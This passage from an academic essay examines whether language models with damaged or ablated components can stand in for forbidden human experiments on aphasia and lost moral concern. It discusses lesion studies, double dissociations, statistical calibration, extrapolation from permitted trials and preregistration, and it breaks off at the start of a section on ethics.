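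Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, report the most impressive match between a damaged model and human patients. They used records of 278 stroke patients naming 175 pictures, which sorted each response into one of seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, invented word and no response. They showed the same pictures to LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, after adding random noise to one of its 40 layers. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of the layer affected and noise strength, running each 50 times. For 97.8 per cent of the patients, at least one run matched the patient's counts in six or more categories. A count matched if it differed from the patient's by no more than people's own results vary from one test to the next.

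Yang and colleagues had 200,000 runs to choose from, more than 700 for every patient. When they drew only five settings at random, they could match 35 per cent of the patients to the same standard. For comparison, they drew five artificial profiles, sampling each category's count separately to remove any relation between the categories. These matched 26 per cent. The damaged model therefore combines errors in a somewhat human way, but most of the 97.8 per cent match rate comes from searching so many runs.

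The model rarely replaced a word with another that sounds like it, such as "pair" for "pear". In patients who mainly make this mistake, it accounts for about 38 per cent of responses. The model's average never rose above 8.4 per cent, even at its most susceptible layer, probably because it handles words as chunks of text instead of sounds. If one category is allowed to fail, the model can therefore count as matching a patient without reproducing the error that defines the patient's case. A harder test would be to choose the setting from half of a patient's answers and check whether it predicts the other half, or the same patient's errors when completing sentences.

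An overlapping team used the same model for *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, which compares the location of damage as well as the errors. The comparison has three steps:

1. From patients' records, the researchers derived equations that predict, from a person's errors, how badly a stroke damaged each of 24 brain regions.
2. They entered the damaged model's errors into these equations, which gave a "virtual" brain lesion.
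3. They found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and compared the virtual lesion with those patients' real ones.

The virtual lesion resembled the lesions of matched patients more than those of random patients in 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions, compared with about half expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

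These figures are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. The equations were already fitted to patients' errors and lesions, so even an invented list of error rates within the human range would tend to produce a predicted lesion resembling those of patients with those errors. The calculation does not use the location of the damage in the model. The researchers maintain that their method does not guarantee the alignment, and a control with invented error profiles would show how much of it comes from the model. They accept that the result does not establish whether the model and the brain are organised alike. Two of them part-own companies that hold patents on the technique.

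The two studies also disagree about what each layer does. In the Rosetta Stone study, the earliest layers were fairly robust, and errors of meaning peaked when noise was added to roughly layers 8 to 20. Yang and colleagues found that damage to the earliest layers did the most harm and that errors of meaning came mainly from layers 17 to 29. The studies may have used different ranges of noise, which could explain the disagreement. But if the symptoms of damaging a layer depend on the strength of the noise, no layer is a good counterpart to a brain region.

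The noise may explain why damage to one layer mattered so much in this model and so little in the 7-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues multiplied each chosen weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. At a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of those weights change sign. The damaged layer then sends wrong signals to later layers, while a zeroed component sends nothing. Strokes can kill tissue or leave it active but working badly, so either method might suit a model of aphasia. But the forbidden experiment requires an absence of concern, and scrambling whatever computes concern could produce something quite different.

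### The step from damage to parts

Suppose that the matches were much better than this. Researchers would still need an argument that leads from the model to people, and it usually goes like this:

1. Damaging part X of a model changes behaviour B.
2. People show behaviour B.
3. So people have a part that does what X does.

The forbidden experiment adds a further step, that a person who lost this part would change as the model did.

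The third line does not follow from the first two. A pocket calculator and a schoolgirl both give 56 for seven times eight. Breaking one of the calculator's circuits stops it from multiplying, but the girl need not have anything like that circuit, since she may have learned her tables by heart.

Neuropsychologists have long used a more careful version of this argument, which concerns two abilities instead of one. In a dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. That alone doesn't show that the abilities rely on different parts of the mind, because the impaired one may just be harder. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read every invented word and every regularly spelled word but only 47 per cent of irregular ones. Patient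 WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one system for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind drawing conclusions about the normal mind from patients with brain damage. The mind has to consist of separable components, and healthy people have to share roughly the same ones. Damage also has to leave the normal system minus a component, rather than some new arrangement. The assumption of separable components is doubtful for language models, because much of a model's moral judgment depends on a circuit it also uses to judge tents and party manners.

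Even with two patients, the pattern can mislead. Suppose that naming pictures and repeating sentences depend on the same mental resource but in different ways. Patient A has 70 per cent of it left, names 80 per cent of the pictures and repeats 95 per cent of the sentences. Patient B has 30 per cent left, names 50 per cent of the pictures and repeats 20 per cent of the sentences. A is better at repeating than naming and B is better at naming than repeating, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost. A's higher scores on both tasks are a clue that a single resource could explain the pattern. In a strong double dissociation, each patient does better than the other on one task, as KT and WB do.

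### A double dissociation without separate modules

In 1995, David Plaut showed that even a strong double dissociation may not reveal separate modules. He started with two patients who had trouble reading different kinds of words.

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

The obvious explanation is that the brain stores abstract and concrete words separately. Plaut examined a small neural network that had no separate parts for the two kinds of word. It had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Letters activated some of 98 features of meaning, such as those describing a physical object, and these features activated sounds. "Clean-up" units corrected meanings that were nearly right.

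When Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, the network mostly lost abstract words, as the patient PW did. When he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it mostly lost concrete words, as the patient CAV did. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but Bullinaria explains that concrete words depended more on the clean-up units because they had more features of meaning. Abstract words had few features and depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

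Plaut also found that random damage to either place could produce either deficit. Someone who ran a single lesion, or ran many and kept the most interesting one, could therefore have linked either deficit to either place. Picking the best of 50 runs for each stroke patient raises the same concern.

*Commentary on Thomas* lists several classic double dissociations that networks with one integrated system might also explain, including the one between regular and irregular past tenses. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot be a general method for finding the mind's modules. He adds that even one dissociation can be informative if a whole class of models fails to reproduce it. For example, WB lost the ability to read invented words but could still read real ones, and some networks cannot reproduce this pattern when damaged.

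Bullinaria is less impressed by Plaut's network because he thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also argues that many double dissociations in artificial networks come from their small size. In a network with few units, one connection can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module by itself. As he made his networks larger and spread the processing more widely, the double dissociations turned into single ones. The items the networks had learned best, which occurred often or followed a consistent pattern, survived damage longest.

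Language models are much larger than any of these networks, so this second finding may matter more for moral edits than Plaut's does. Nearly everything people write about abandoning babies condemns it, while writing about killing one person to save five is divided. Almost any damage that weakens a model's judgments could therefore change its verdict on the killing but not on the abandonment. The patients with prefrontal damage showed the same pattern, so a researcher who saw it in a damaged model might think the edit had removed the emotion the patients had lost. To rule out a general weakening of judgment as the cause, researchers would need to compare dilemmas on which the unedited model gives equally strong verdicts.

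### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Different mechanisms can produce the same result, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, uses this to argue that agreement between models and people does not explain how people think. If a model worked as people do, its answers would resemble theirs, but the resemblance can have other causes. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin have set out formally why inferring a shared mechanism from the resemblance is a mistake. It affirms the consequent, arguing from "if P then Q" and Q to P.

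The argument is valid only when it starts from a mismatch in errors. If the two processes were alike, damage should produce similar errors, so a clear mismatch is evidence that they differ. This gives the mismatches in *Artificial Aphasias* more weight than the matches that Yang and colleagues found by searching. A mismatch still isn't decisive, because it can come from something incidental to the process in question, such as the model having no sounds to confuse.

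Lin also repeats a mathematical argument by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues that building a system that behaves like a person in all circumstances is computationally intractable. This means that the resources needed grow far faster than the size of the problem. If so, any model that matches people on the available tests will differ from them somewhere else. Even if the argument is correct, it may do little to weaken the proposal, which only needs the model to resemble people in one capacity over a certain range of situations. But the argument does make it risky to assume that the resemblance extends beyond the range researchers have tested, and the forbidden experiment lies outside that range.

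A shared process between a model and people becomes more plausible as more kinds of evidence match. If a model makes the same errors as people, learns in the same order and breaks down in the same ways under several kinds of damage, there are fewer rival explanations than if it only gets the same total score. Psychologists have no better method for inferring that two people share a process. But biologists who study a mouse's kidney to learn about a person's have an additional reason for confidence, because mice and people inherited their kidneys from a common ancestor, whereas a language model is connected to people through the text they wrote.

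Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how lesions can mislead even when every detail of a system is available. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the chip of an early home computer running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games because each did a tiny part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, which that game happened to need in that form. A researcher using the usual logic of lesions would wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong.

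Disabling the chip's whole adding circuit would have been more informative than disabling one transistor at a time, but the researcher would have to know already that the chip adds. Ablating a "concern" direction has the same difficulty. If harm endorsement rises, the direction may have carried concern for victims, or something more elementary that these dilemmas needed, such as keeping track of who gets hurt.

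### Damage a model has never met

Training prepares each layer for the values that earlier layers normally send it. Suppose a component always produces a number between 4 and 6. If a researcher sets that number to 0, the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training, and their response may reveal nothing about what the component usually does. If the model then produces answers that approve of cruelty, the edit may have removed the basis for its objections, or the unfamiliar value may have made its answers more or less arbitrary.

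Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing weights with an average value instead of zero. *Artificial Aphasias* tried this and found very similar results, so zero as such was not the cause. An average can still be wrong for a particular text, and ordinary values can be unusual in combination. The paper describes its lesions as a stress test of the model, not a record of what each component normally does.

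Neither brains nor models have practised working with damage, but a brain keeps learning after a stroke. The patients in the picture-naming study had lived with aphasia for almost four years on average and had found new ways to cope, while the researchers tested the models immediately after damaging them. Bullinaria warns that damaged networks often relearn quickly, because much of the information survives, and that researchers should compare patients and networks at the same stage of recovery.

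A woman who permanently lost her concern for others would spend years watching how colleagues and friends reacted to her, and might learn to imitate what she no longer felt. An edited model with fixed weights shows at most how she might behave just after the loss. Researchers could train the edited model further on ordinary text and test it again. If it soon condemned cruelty as before, that would be a reason to expect the edit's effects to fade with experience, though it wouldn't show that a person would recover in the same way.

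### What models can contribute without being copies

Several defenders of models in psychology accept most of these objections and make more modest claims. These are easier to support, but most of them are not a sufficient basis for the forbidden experiment.

One defence relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that an information-processing system can be described at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes how physical or artificial parts carry out those steps. Birds that flap and birds that soar use different techniques, but aerodynamics constrains them both. Similarly, a model and a person might face the same problem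 even though neurons and weight matrices have little in common.

This answers the objection that models aren't made of brain cells. It also raises a difficulty, because the problem a system is trained to solve affects how it behaves. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, so the gap presumably arises because GPT-4 was trained to predict words and 30 is the more common number in ordinary text. A model's judgement of an unusual act may likewise lean toward whatever people usually write after similar words.

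Ablation acts on the lower levels. Removing a direction changes how the model represents something, so even if people and the model share a problem at the top level, the result applies to people only if they represent that thing in a comparable way.

A second defence treats models as proofs of possibility. If a theory says that nothing can do Q without P, one system that does Q without P refutes it, however unlike a person that system is. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, argue this way about logic. Participants in an existing experiment had to work out from examples the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy", which might mean "blue or small, but not both". The best earlier models of this learning had logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" built in. Language models, which have no such operations built in, fitted people's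 behaviour at least as well. That is good evidence against the view that a network needs built-in logic to learn such rules the way people do.

Plaut's network also shows that a double dissociation can arise without a module for each kind of word. Neither case depends on whether the human mind works like the network, because each shows only that a certain inference about people is unsafe.

Models can also suggest hypotheses. Loo and colleagues found that the language models behaved as if they used different rules from those in the earlier theory, and they propose that psychologists take these rules seriously as a rival account of human concepts. Experiments on people would then have to test that account. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, similarly regards language models as exploratory tools that need to be combined with other methods.

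Flórez Sánchez distinguishes two grounds for trusting a model that nobody fully understands: a record of correct predictions, and evidence that its internal process resembles the process it represents. Weather forecasters can rely largely on the first. The forbidden experiment has no such record, so its defenders would have to rely on the second, which is the weaker ground even for language.

### What a text predictor lacks

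People and models are harder to compare on moral judgment than on picture naming. If a person and a damaged model both call a pear an apple, they have at least made the same mistake in the same task. But when a person and a model both say it is wrong to push a man off a bridge, much of what produced the person's answer may have no counterpart in the model.

Human moral judgment is partly bodily. People sweat and tremble when they think they are hurting somebody, and those with blunted social emotions answer some dilemmas differently, so feeling probably contributes to moral judgment. Lin argues that a model's grasp of emotion consists only of learned associations between words. He cites research in which inducing emotions during bargaining games affected people's choices, while GPT-4 mostly kept choosing consistently and rationally. His claim may be too strong, since models do contain internal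 representations of pain that researchers can steer and ablate. But a model has no body to react when such a representation becomes active, and removing the representation is not obviously like removing a feeling.

The stakes also differ. A person who betrays a friend may lose the friend, whereas a model that recommends betrayal in a test loses nothing. People also learn to judge such acts among others who remember, retaliate and forgive. The model's training does include something a little like punishment, because human raters mark replies as better or worse and developers adjust the weights accordingly. Children also learn from disapproval, but a child can dread the next scolding and change her behaviour to avoid it, whereas developers change the model between one version and the next.

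The most serious difference between the patients and a model may be how they developed. The six patients with prefrontal damage grew up with ordinary emotions, which helped them form habits and learn rules for decades before their injuries, and they kept the rules afterward. In a language model, the rules and whatever resembles concern come from the same training text, and nobody has shown that one helped to form the other. Removing a direction from the trained model may therefore leave something quite unlike what remains in an adult after such an injury.

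Language models have no bodies, yet they rate simple acts much as people do. This shows that a system can reproduce people's ratings without bodily emotion if it is trained on vast amounts of text by people who have such emotion. Because the models depend on that text, they can't be used to find out whether creatures without bodily emotion would ever have arrived at ordinary moral judgments by themselves.

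The third premise therefore has very little support in the case of morality. Aphasia researchers have thousands of samples and a shared scale, and they have found a partial resemblance in the errors but no stable correspondence between parts. For morality, researchers have only a few small groups of patients and the Knobe comparison.

Damaged models could still help check arguments about those patients. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the patients' answers to a missing emotional reaction. If an ablated model with no bodily emotion also approved more sacrifices while still rejecting selfish harm, that would show that the pattern of answers alone can't establish this explanation, though the explanation could still be correct.

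Researchers can also use a model to decide what to ask the patients next. The circuit involved in judging cruelty is also involved in judging tents and party manners, which suggests that people with impaired moral judgment may judge prudence and manners oddly too. Researchers could test this by giving them the same pairs of phrases. Bullinaria's networks suggest that the patients may have kept the verdicts they had practised most. Researchers could test this with harms that nearly everyone rejects but hardly anyone has thought about. If the patients approved of more of these harms than healthy people did, lack of practice would explain part of what now looks like lost emotion.

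## Whether results can be checked when the human experiment is forbidden

When a model is used to suggest new questions for patients, its mistakes do little harm, because researchers will correct them using the patients' answers. The fourth premise is the stronger claim that an edited model's behaviour predicts what people would do if they changed in the same way. Researchers normally come to trust a substitute by comparing it with what it replaces, but when the human experiment is forbidden, they have no human results to compare with the model's.

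Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates measurements, which must concern something that exists, from forecasts, which concern an outcome that has not happened yet. An edited model's answer fits neither category well, because no people with the corresponding change exist to be measured and no outcome will ever show whether the forecast was right.

### Two ways to justify a stand-in

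Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast two strategies for drawing conclusions about people from model answers. One is heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model agrees with people in some cases, then treat the two as interchangeable in related cases without human data. The evidence may be a high correlation, such as the one for moral ratings, effects that point in the same direction, or human judges' inability to tell the two sets of answers apart. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers would extend this reasoning to famous experimental designs at new levels of ethical risk, such as the Stanford Prison experiment.

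Their main objection is that small errors can seriously distort results if they vary with the thing being studied. If a model slightly overestimates one group's donations and slightly underestimates another's, its average error may be zero while its estimate of the difference between the groups is badly wrong. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet conclusions drawn from them were biased by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

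They argue that simple substitution is safe under two conditions. The model must not have trained on the scenarios, and replacing human answers with the model's must not change the averages researchers use to calculate their result. A researcher who knew that the second condition held would have little need for the simulation.

In statistical calibration, researchers collect human answers for part of the study, measure the model's error on that part, and correct the rest, so they don't have to assume that the model is accurate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets a deployment rule that researchers use a model's estimates only after calibrating and validating them on human participants.

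### The correction and what it needs

For an average, such as mean harm endorsement, the simplest corrected estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with description x. The first term is the mean prediction for a large set of N described people. The second is the mean difference between n real people's answers, Yᵢ, and the model's predictions for them. If the predictions are ten points too high on average, the second term is about −10 and cancels the error.

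The method requires that the real people come from the same population as the described people, that the model did not train on the real people's answers, and that there are enough real people to estimate the gap reliably.

This table gives invented results for a permitted study of a drug that dulls concern for others for an afternoon. The figures show harm endorsement in per cent, with 20,000 described people and 1,000 real people in each condition.

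| Condition | Model, described people | Model, real people | Real people's own answers | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60 | 61 | 48 | 60 + (48 − 61) = 47 |
| Placebo | 40 | 39 | 42 | 40 + (42 − 39) = 43 |
| Effect of the drug | 20 | 22 | 6 | 4 |

The model alone puts the effect at 20 points, and the correction reduces it to 4. The real people showed an effect of 6 points, but the model predicts a slightly larger effect for them (22 points) than for the described people (20). This suggests that the human sample happened to include somewhat more responsive people, so the model's predictions lower the estimate from 6 points to 4.

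If the change were permanent, no ethics board would approve the experiment, and the top row of the third column would be empty. With n = 0, the correction would be an average of zero answers, which is undefined. Simulating a million people instead of 20,000 would narrow the margin of error around 20 but would not move the estimate closer to 4.

The researcher can still get human data for the placebo row, since nobody objects to questioning unaltered people, but those data cannot correct the model's error about the effect of the alteration. Correcting the placebo row alone gives an effect of 60 − 43 = 17. Applying the same three-point correction to both rows gives 63 − 43 = 20, the model's original estimate, because identical corrections cancel in the subtraction.

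In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, fairly old models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a real experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. The simulated answers' resemblance to people's was a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was 0.10.

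They also chose prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to if the experiment were forbidden. The prompt that made the answers most realistic increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Another prompt reduced the error in 8 of 9 combinations, but choosing by realism would not consistently have selected it.

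Where human data exist, the model's predictions usually add little. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as an estimate from 11,275 human decisions alone. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the model's bias would be just as happy using only those answers.

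### Extrapolating from permitted experiments

Researchers can't collect human data from a forbidden experiment, but they can test the model on many permitted ones. To infer its accuracy on the forbidden experiment from those results, they must assume that it makes the same kind of error in both settings.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller extrapolation in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*. They fine-tuned four open models on eight vaccination experiments and six surveys, then used them to simulate participants in two other vaccination trials, in Ghana and Sweden. A payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the Swedish participants held back for the test. The four models' simulations gave effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. As Batistoni and colleagues note, earlier trials strengthen a new one only if they are exchangeable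 with it, and even trials chosen for their similarity did not help enough here.

Further training on a small pilot from the trial brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. But the predicted effects followed the pilot's results, including its sampling errors, and were no more reliable than a forecast of no effect. GPT-4o, without extra training, estimated the Swedish effect at 4.2 percentage points, which matches the published estimate for the whole trial. That estimate came out before the model was trained, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

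*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested extrapolation from individuals to groups. It used three published experiments on foreign policy. One examined whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost, another whether deaths make an incident seem deliberately hostile, and the third whether people devalue a proposal because an adversary wrote it. In the human studies, 760 people had decided alone and 771 groups had decided after discussion, either as equals or with a leader. GPT-4o played each participant.

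For people deciding alone, the simulation correctly classified all three effects as positive, negative or not clearly different from zero. But Zhu and colleagues had chosen the prompt partly because it did well on these same tasks. Of two other prompts that described the respondents, one got a single effect right and the other got two.

The groups were a harder test. The simulation gave the right classification in four of six comparisons and the right direction in five. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11 per cent of the time. Discussion had not significantly weakened any of the three biases in people, so a forecaster who assumed that groups would respond as individuals do would probably have done well too.

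One of the failures involved loss of life, which made human groups of equals more inclined to see hostile intent but had no clear effect on the simulated groups. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the models focused on the phrase "without further information" and argued for caution, giving the deaths little weight. A model used to study concern for victims could make the same mistake whenever a dilemma contains a similar phrase.

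The simulation also failed to show who responds most. Of 108 possible links between a personal characteristic and the size of an effect, six were statistically clear in people and 11 in the simulation, but none appeared in both. In the forbidden experiment, researchers would need this information to tell which people become predatory when they lose concern for others and which only become cold.

Zhu and colleagues also tried calibration. With a quarter of the human results available, the average error in the individual experiments was about 0.085 when they combined those results with model predictions and 0.086 using the human results alone. The tuned version of the method typically gave the model's predictions a weight of only 0.11 to 0.12, where 1 is full weight.

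Ethics boards approve only mild and brief changes, so a model that predicted every permitted experiment perfectly could still fail on the forbidden one. Milgram's results show how much behavior can change just beyond a limit. All 40 of his participants went as far as 300 volts, but 14 then refused to go on to the end. If the experiment had stopped at 300 volts, it would have recorded complete obedience.

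Losing concern for others could have a similar threshold. Suppose that, in permitted experiments, drugs reduce concern by 5, 10 and 20 per cent and raise harm endorsement by 1, 2 and 4 points. A straight line through these invented results predicts a rise of 20 points when all concern is gone. But the results are equally consistent with a rise of 5 points, if habit and knowledge of the rules restrain people instead, or 60 points, if even a little concern is enough to keep most people decent.

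### Patients, accidents and old experiments

Some of the changes that ethics boards forbid have occurred through nature and history, so researchers could check an edited model against brain-injured patients. This comparison assumes that the injury removed the same capacity as the edit and left the same things intact. The patients with prefrontal damage probably do not meet this condition, since they also had trouble controlling anger when provoked. Matching them on every task would mean reproducing an injury with several effects, so a model that did not match them might still be right about what happens when only concern is lost.

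Another problem is that the six patients had no earlier records to allow a before-and-after comparison. A soldier who answered moral questions on enlisting and later suffered a head wound would provide one. But wounds are not randomly assigned, and the war could have changed the soldier's moral views even without an injury.

Events that affect whole populations, such as famines or civil wars, have a similar weakness as evidence. People living through them often treat strangers worse, but they are also hungry, frightened and short of choices. A researcher who used their conduct to check a model without concern for others would have to assume that these people had lost that concern too. Many of them may have cared as much as before but been unable to act on it.

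A model may also match a published record because that record was in its training data. Hullman and colleagues' condition about training data is hard to satisfy here, because the studies of prefrontal patients are well known and most developers do not release their training text. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies comparing models with people tested the models on new scenarios that people had also predicted. One suggestion that might help, reported in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), is to build an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. Hospitals may hold unpublished test results from patients with the relevant injuries, and a researcher could record the model's predictions before opening the files.

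Experiments done before the modern ethics rules offer another test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1963 and ask it to predict Milgram's results. This would be a fair forecast of an experiment that no review board would now approve in full. Milgram's students expected about 1 per cent of people to reach 450 volts, a prediction that would be easy to beat. However, there are very few such experiments, and the well-known ones put ordinary people under pressure without removing their concern for others. Success would therefore support predictions about how people act in harsh situations more than predictions about people whose psychology has been altered.

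### Predicting a study before anyone runs it

The surest way to prevent recall is to have a model predict the results of a permitted study before they exist. The best evidence that models can do this comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models without web access the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the effects. She compared the forecasts with results that first became public after each model's training data ended. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

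The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about half a point. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a typical error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models' forecasts also tended to be less accurate for effects where they gave wider ranges.

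Older work supports the same conclusion. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Miller reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, with similar accuracy for studies published after the model's training.

These results are far better than those from the vaccination trials, and several differences could explain the gap. Vivalt used much newer models and asked them directly for the size of an effect. Batistoni and colleagues had older or smaller models play individual participants, then calculated the effect from their answers. Vivalt's figures also cover many questions, while the vaccination results come from only two trials, which may have been hard to predict. The vaccination trials are therefore not enough to conclude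 that models cannot predict how people respond to interventions.

It is less clear whether the good forecasts support the proposal, because they came from unedited models that drew on their training text to predict results. Their record supports using an unedited model to predict what would happen to people who lost their concern for others. The proposal instead has an edited model stand in for a participant, and that method has no such record of successful predictions.

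Researchers could begin to test the fourth premise with a drug that is permitted in human studies. Levodopa made people less altruistic in one such study, so a team could choose a model edit meant to imitate the drug, publish the edited model's answers to 50 new dilemmas, and only then give levodopa to volunteers. If the edited model predicted which dilemmas the volunteers would answer differently on the drug, and did so better than an unedited model prompted to forecast the changes, that would be the first real evidence for the premise. Several successes with different drugs and tasks would be stronger evidence.

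To apply that record to the forbidden experiment, researchers would need to assume that whatever made the predictions right for a mild change lasting an afternoon would also make them right for a total and permanent one. Vivalt's data are a reason for caution, because a few papers with unusually large errors account for much of the models' overall error. An experiment that removed people's concern for others would itself be unusual. The fourth premise currently has no direct support, and permitted studies could at most support it for small changes.

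### Choosing until the right answer appears

Without a human result for comparison, a researcher has no independent way to tell a good set-up from a bad one. The researcher could then keep the set-up whose results look most sensible, which will often be the results that match their own views.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter for unedited models. He simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about racial preference and one about whether people get what they deserve. He did this in 252 defensible ways, which differed in the model, the settings for randomness or reasoning effort, how much information about each person the prompt included, and whether the questions were presented together or separately. The correlation between the questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged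 from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

Small changes altered the conclusion. The most accurate version gave a correlation of 0.24 with the randomness setting at 1, but −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5. The human figure is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and the simulations' typical error was about as large as the error from using one half of the human sample to predict the other. But a researcher without human data would not know which of the 252 versions to believe. Cummins also re-ran part of the study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon samples, using 66 alternative set-ups, and the match between model and human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

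A researcher who edits a model must also choose the examples that define the direction, the layers to change, the kind of edit and its strength. Strength is the most troublesome choice because its units don't correspond to any measure in humans. Suppose that steering against concern raises harm endorsement from 20 per cent to 26 per cent at strength 1, to 41 per cent at strength 2 and to 78 per cent at strength 4. A researcher who thinks that decency depends on concern can report strength 4 and call the others too weak, while one who thinks that habit is enough can report strength 1 and say that the stronger edits damaged the model. With human data, they could find the strength that matches a known change in people. Ablation avoids the question of strength by removing the whole direction, but the researcher still has to choose the direction and layers.

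Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data, so readers can see whether they changed anything afterwards. Batistoni and colleagues registered their models, training data, prompts, settings and measures of success in advance, listed their departures from the plan, and labelled the unplanned analyses as exploratory. A study of an edited model could also register the direction, the layers, the strength, and which result would count against the hypothesis.

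Preregistration gives weaker protection in studies of models than in studies of people, because a researcher can easily try 200 edits to a model in a weekend and register the best one. Nobody could secretly run a drug trial that many times before registering it. One remedy is to have another team write the dilemmas after registration. Another is to report the results of every reasonable set-up, as Cummins did, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a few of them.

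Even an honest preregistered plan does not settle how strong the ablation should be. Ten teams could register ten different strengths, follow their plans exactly and get ten different answers. Preregistration would show that no team had chosen its strength after seeing the results, but readers would still not know which edit, if any, corresponds to a person who has stopped caring about others.

### Uses that need no human result

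A simulated run can still reveal faults in a study's design. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. It also flags details that are missing, unclear or contradictory. Twelve social scientists each used it on a study they knew and reviewed 98 flagged problems between them. A researcher planning a permitted drug study could use such a run to discover that two questions contradict each other, or that the procedure never records a refusal. These faults are in the procedure whether or not the simulated answers resemble real people's.

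In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman also suggests using models to challenge a researcher's expectations. For the drug study, a model could generate one set of data in which losing some concern changes nothing, another in which everybody becomes slightly harsher, and a third in which one person in ten becomes much harsher and the rest stay the same. The last two could have the same average. If the planned analysis would not distinguish them, the researcher can change it before giving anyone a drug.

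Models can also help researchers decide which hypotheses to test first, though screening for significant results alone could be useless. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. They also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, a screen with those rates would pass about 8 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. Both rates are maximums and may come from different models, so a typical screen would probably do better.

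Ranking hypotheses by the size of the predicted effect should work better, because models tend to get the direction of large effects right. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. An edited model's answers might shift a lot in dilemmas about strangers and hardly at all in dilemmas about relatives. That would be a reason to include both kinds in the next drug study, to test whether the volunteers' answers follow the same pattern.

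Finding a flaw in an argument requires the least from a model, because no human need ever have responded as the model does. Someone might argue that an intervention must have reduced people's concern for victims if it makes them approve more sacrifices and leaves their factual knowledge intact. A researcher could look for an edit that makes a model more likely to choose any proposed action, including harmless ones, without weakening its preference for sparing victims when neither option requires it to act. If that model also approved more sacrifices and kept its factual knowledge, the argument would need another premise to rule out a general readiness to act.

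## Ethical questions that remain when no human takes part

An edited model can hurt people even if its answers predict nothing, because somebody may believe them. People who defend the fifth premise, that running the study wrongs no one, usually mean that it wrongs no participants, since nobody gives a shock or loses their concern for others.

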